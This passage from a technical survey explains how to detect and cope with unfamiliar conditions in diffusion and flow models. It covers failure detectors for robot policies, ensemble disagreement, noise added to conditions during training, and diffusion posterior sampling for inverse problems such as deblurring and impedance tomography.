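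With its most sensitive threshold, FIPER caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. A stricter threshold caught 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. For the stricter version, Römer and colleagues prove a limit on the false alarm rate, which they set between 1% and 10%. The proof covers only familiar situations, but the tests included unfamiliar ones.

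FIPER could miss the replay that He and colleagues observed. If a policy repeats a training movement with low action entropy when shown an irrelevant image, FIPER raises no alarm.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested nine scores on diffusion and flow policies. The best score trains a separate flow model on the observations and runs it backwards to find the noise that would generate the current observation. Unfamiliar observations tend to correspond to abnormally large noise values, as the horse did in the face model. With flow policies in simulation, this score ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons, while distance to clusters did so in 3.

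Even so, Xu and colleagues found that learned scores sometimes depended more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Thresholds set on familiar runs also worked poorly on real robots in new situations, such as wiping a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. In some tests, nearly every successful run triggered an alarm, though many of these runs were slow or jerky, so some alarms may have been reasonable.

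### Disagreement between separately trained models

Another approach is to train several networks on the same data and check whether they agree. Researchers can separate disagreement from ordinary sampling variety by comparing each network's average output, or by giving every network the same starting noise, as *EMoE* (2025) does. Two accurate networks at the obstacle both average 0, so they agree even though their samples vary. If one network always returned 3 at an unfamiliar condition and another always returned 5, they would disagree without any variation in either network's samples.

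In experiments by Tsakonas and colleagues, an ensemble of three flow models detected hot spots fairly well. It also made the most accurate temperature forecasts, with an average squared error of 0.00067. But it takes three times as much computation to train and run as a single model. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their robot tests because of the computation they require, and because earlier work had found that the random-network method performed better.

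Some methods need less compute than training several full diffusion models. *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks* (2024) trains several copies of only part of a diffusion model. *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (2024) trains one network to generate the weights of many diffusion models.

Disagreement is most useful when the random seed determines how a network extrapolates, as it did for Sethi and colleagues' rotation models. But networks with the same architecture may make the same mistake. If they all learn the smoothest fit in the two-output example, they all return 3 at c = 2. Robot policies that all replay the nearest demonstration could also agree. A full ensemble is somewhat better protected against feature collapse than copies that share one encoder, because separately trained encoders might not all confuse the same inputs.

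### Adding noise to the condition

Designers can also try to make a model respond better to unfamiliar conditions without detecting them. *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation* (2021) does this for a chain of models, where the first generates a small image and the others enlarge it. The enlarging models normally train on real small images, but at run time they receive generated ones with slight errors. Altering the small images during training, for instance by adding noise, stopped these errors from building up along the chain. The paper calls this conditioning augmentation and describes it as crucial to image quality.

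If training adds Gaussian noise of width h to every condition, the ideal denoiser is the earlier mixture model with bumps of width h. The loss then determines the response at every condition. The added noise helps adherence but rules out correct answers beyond the training outputs.

Adding noise to the conditions during training also makes familiar conditions harder to tell apart. If −1 is paired with c = 0 and +1 with c = 1, and the noise has standard deviation h = 0.5, the ideal model returns the wrong output 12% of the time at c = 0. The noise also rarely produces distant conditions. The condition c = 3 is four standard deviations from the nearest training condition, so a real network would see almost no examples there and would still have to extrapolate. The method therefore suits small errors in the condition better than unrelated inputs, such as a picture of a cat. It can also hurt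 performance. When Pan and colleagues added noise to the observations in one step of their robot policy, success on Tool-Hang collapsed.

*Shortest-Path Flow Matching with Mixture-Conditioned Bases for OOD Generalization to Unseen Conditions* learns a different distribution of starting noise for each condition. It assumes that new conditions come from the same overall distribution as the training conditions. A new drug might satisfy this assumption, but an unrelated picture would not.

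### Replacing the learned condition with a measurement model

Some tasks don't need a network that reads the condition. For a blurred photograph or a medical scan, engineers often know how the measurement y arises from the true image x:

y = A(x) + noise

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which *Solving Inverse Problems via Diffusion-Based Priors* (2025) credits to Chung and colleagues (2022), combines this formula with an unconditional diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, the score at each noise level is

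∇ log p(xₜ | y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The diffusion model supplies the term without y. The other term depends on the unknown clean image, so DPS uses the denoiser's current estimate x̂ instead, as *Sequential Posterior Sampling with Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. With Gaussian measurement noise, this moves the sample in the direction that reduces ‖y − A(x̂)‖².

Diffusion samplers that use a formula to relate the output to the measurement y don't need an encoder for y, which could fail on unusual measurements. Users can switch to a different kind of blur by changing A in the formula, without retraining, and can check whether the output is consistent with the measurement. Suppose the only possible outputs are −1 and +1, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and y = x + noise is 3. An exact sampler returns +1 almost every time, leaving a mismatch of 2. That is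 four times the noise's standard deviation, which suggests that either the formula or the diffusion model is wrong for this case. The check can't catch errors in details that the measurement didn't record, because the diffusion model fills those in from its training data.

The main limitation is that A must be known or estimated. *DGSolver* (2025) notes that existing methods depend on this, and that one of them, BlindDPS, estimates A and the image together using several diffusion models. Robot control and text-to-image generation have no comparable formula for computing a camera image from an action or a prompt from a picture.

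DPS is also slow because every step requires a backward pass through the diffusion network. According to *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024), this can greatly increase time and memory use, and the approximation may be inaccurate when noise is high. For example, if a sensor records only distance from zero, outputs of −1 and +1 both give a reading of 1. At high noise, the estimate x̂ is their average, 0, which gives a reading of 0, so DPS computes a mismatch even though both possible outputs fit the measurement.

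Newer methods are designed to reduce these problems. *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) covers linear A. For each direction in the data, its sampler uses the measurement if the signal there is strong enough, and otherwise uses the diffusion model. The sampler had the best results on at least three of four metrics in most of the paper's tasks. *Diffusion Graph Posterior Sampling for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends posterior sampling to electrical impedance tomography, where A is nonlinear. This technique reconstructs the inside of an object from electrical measurements at its surface.
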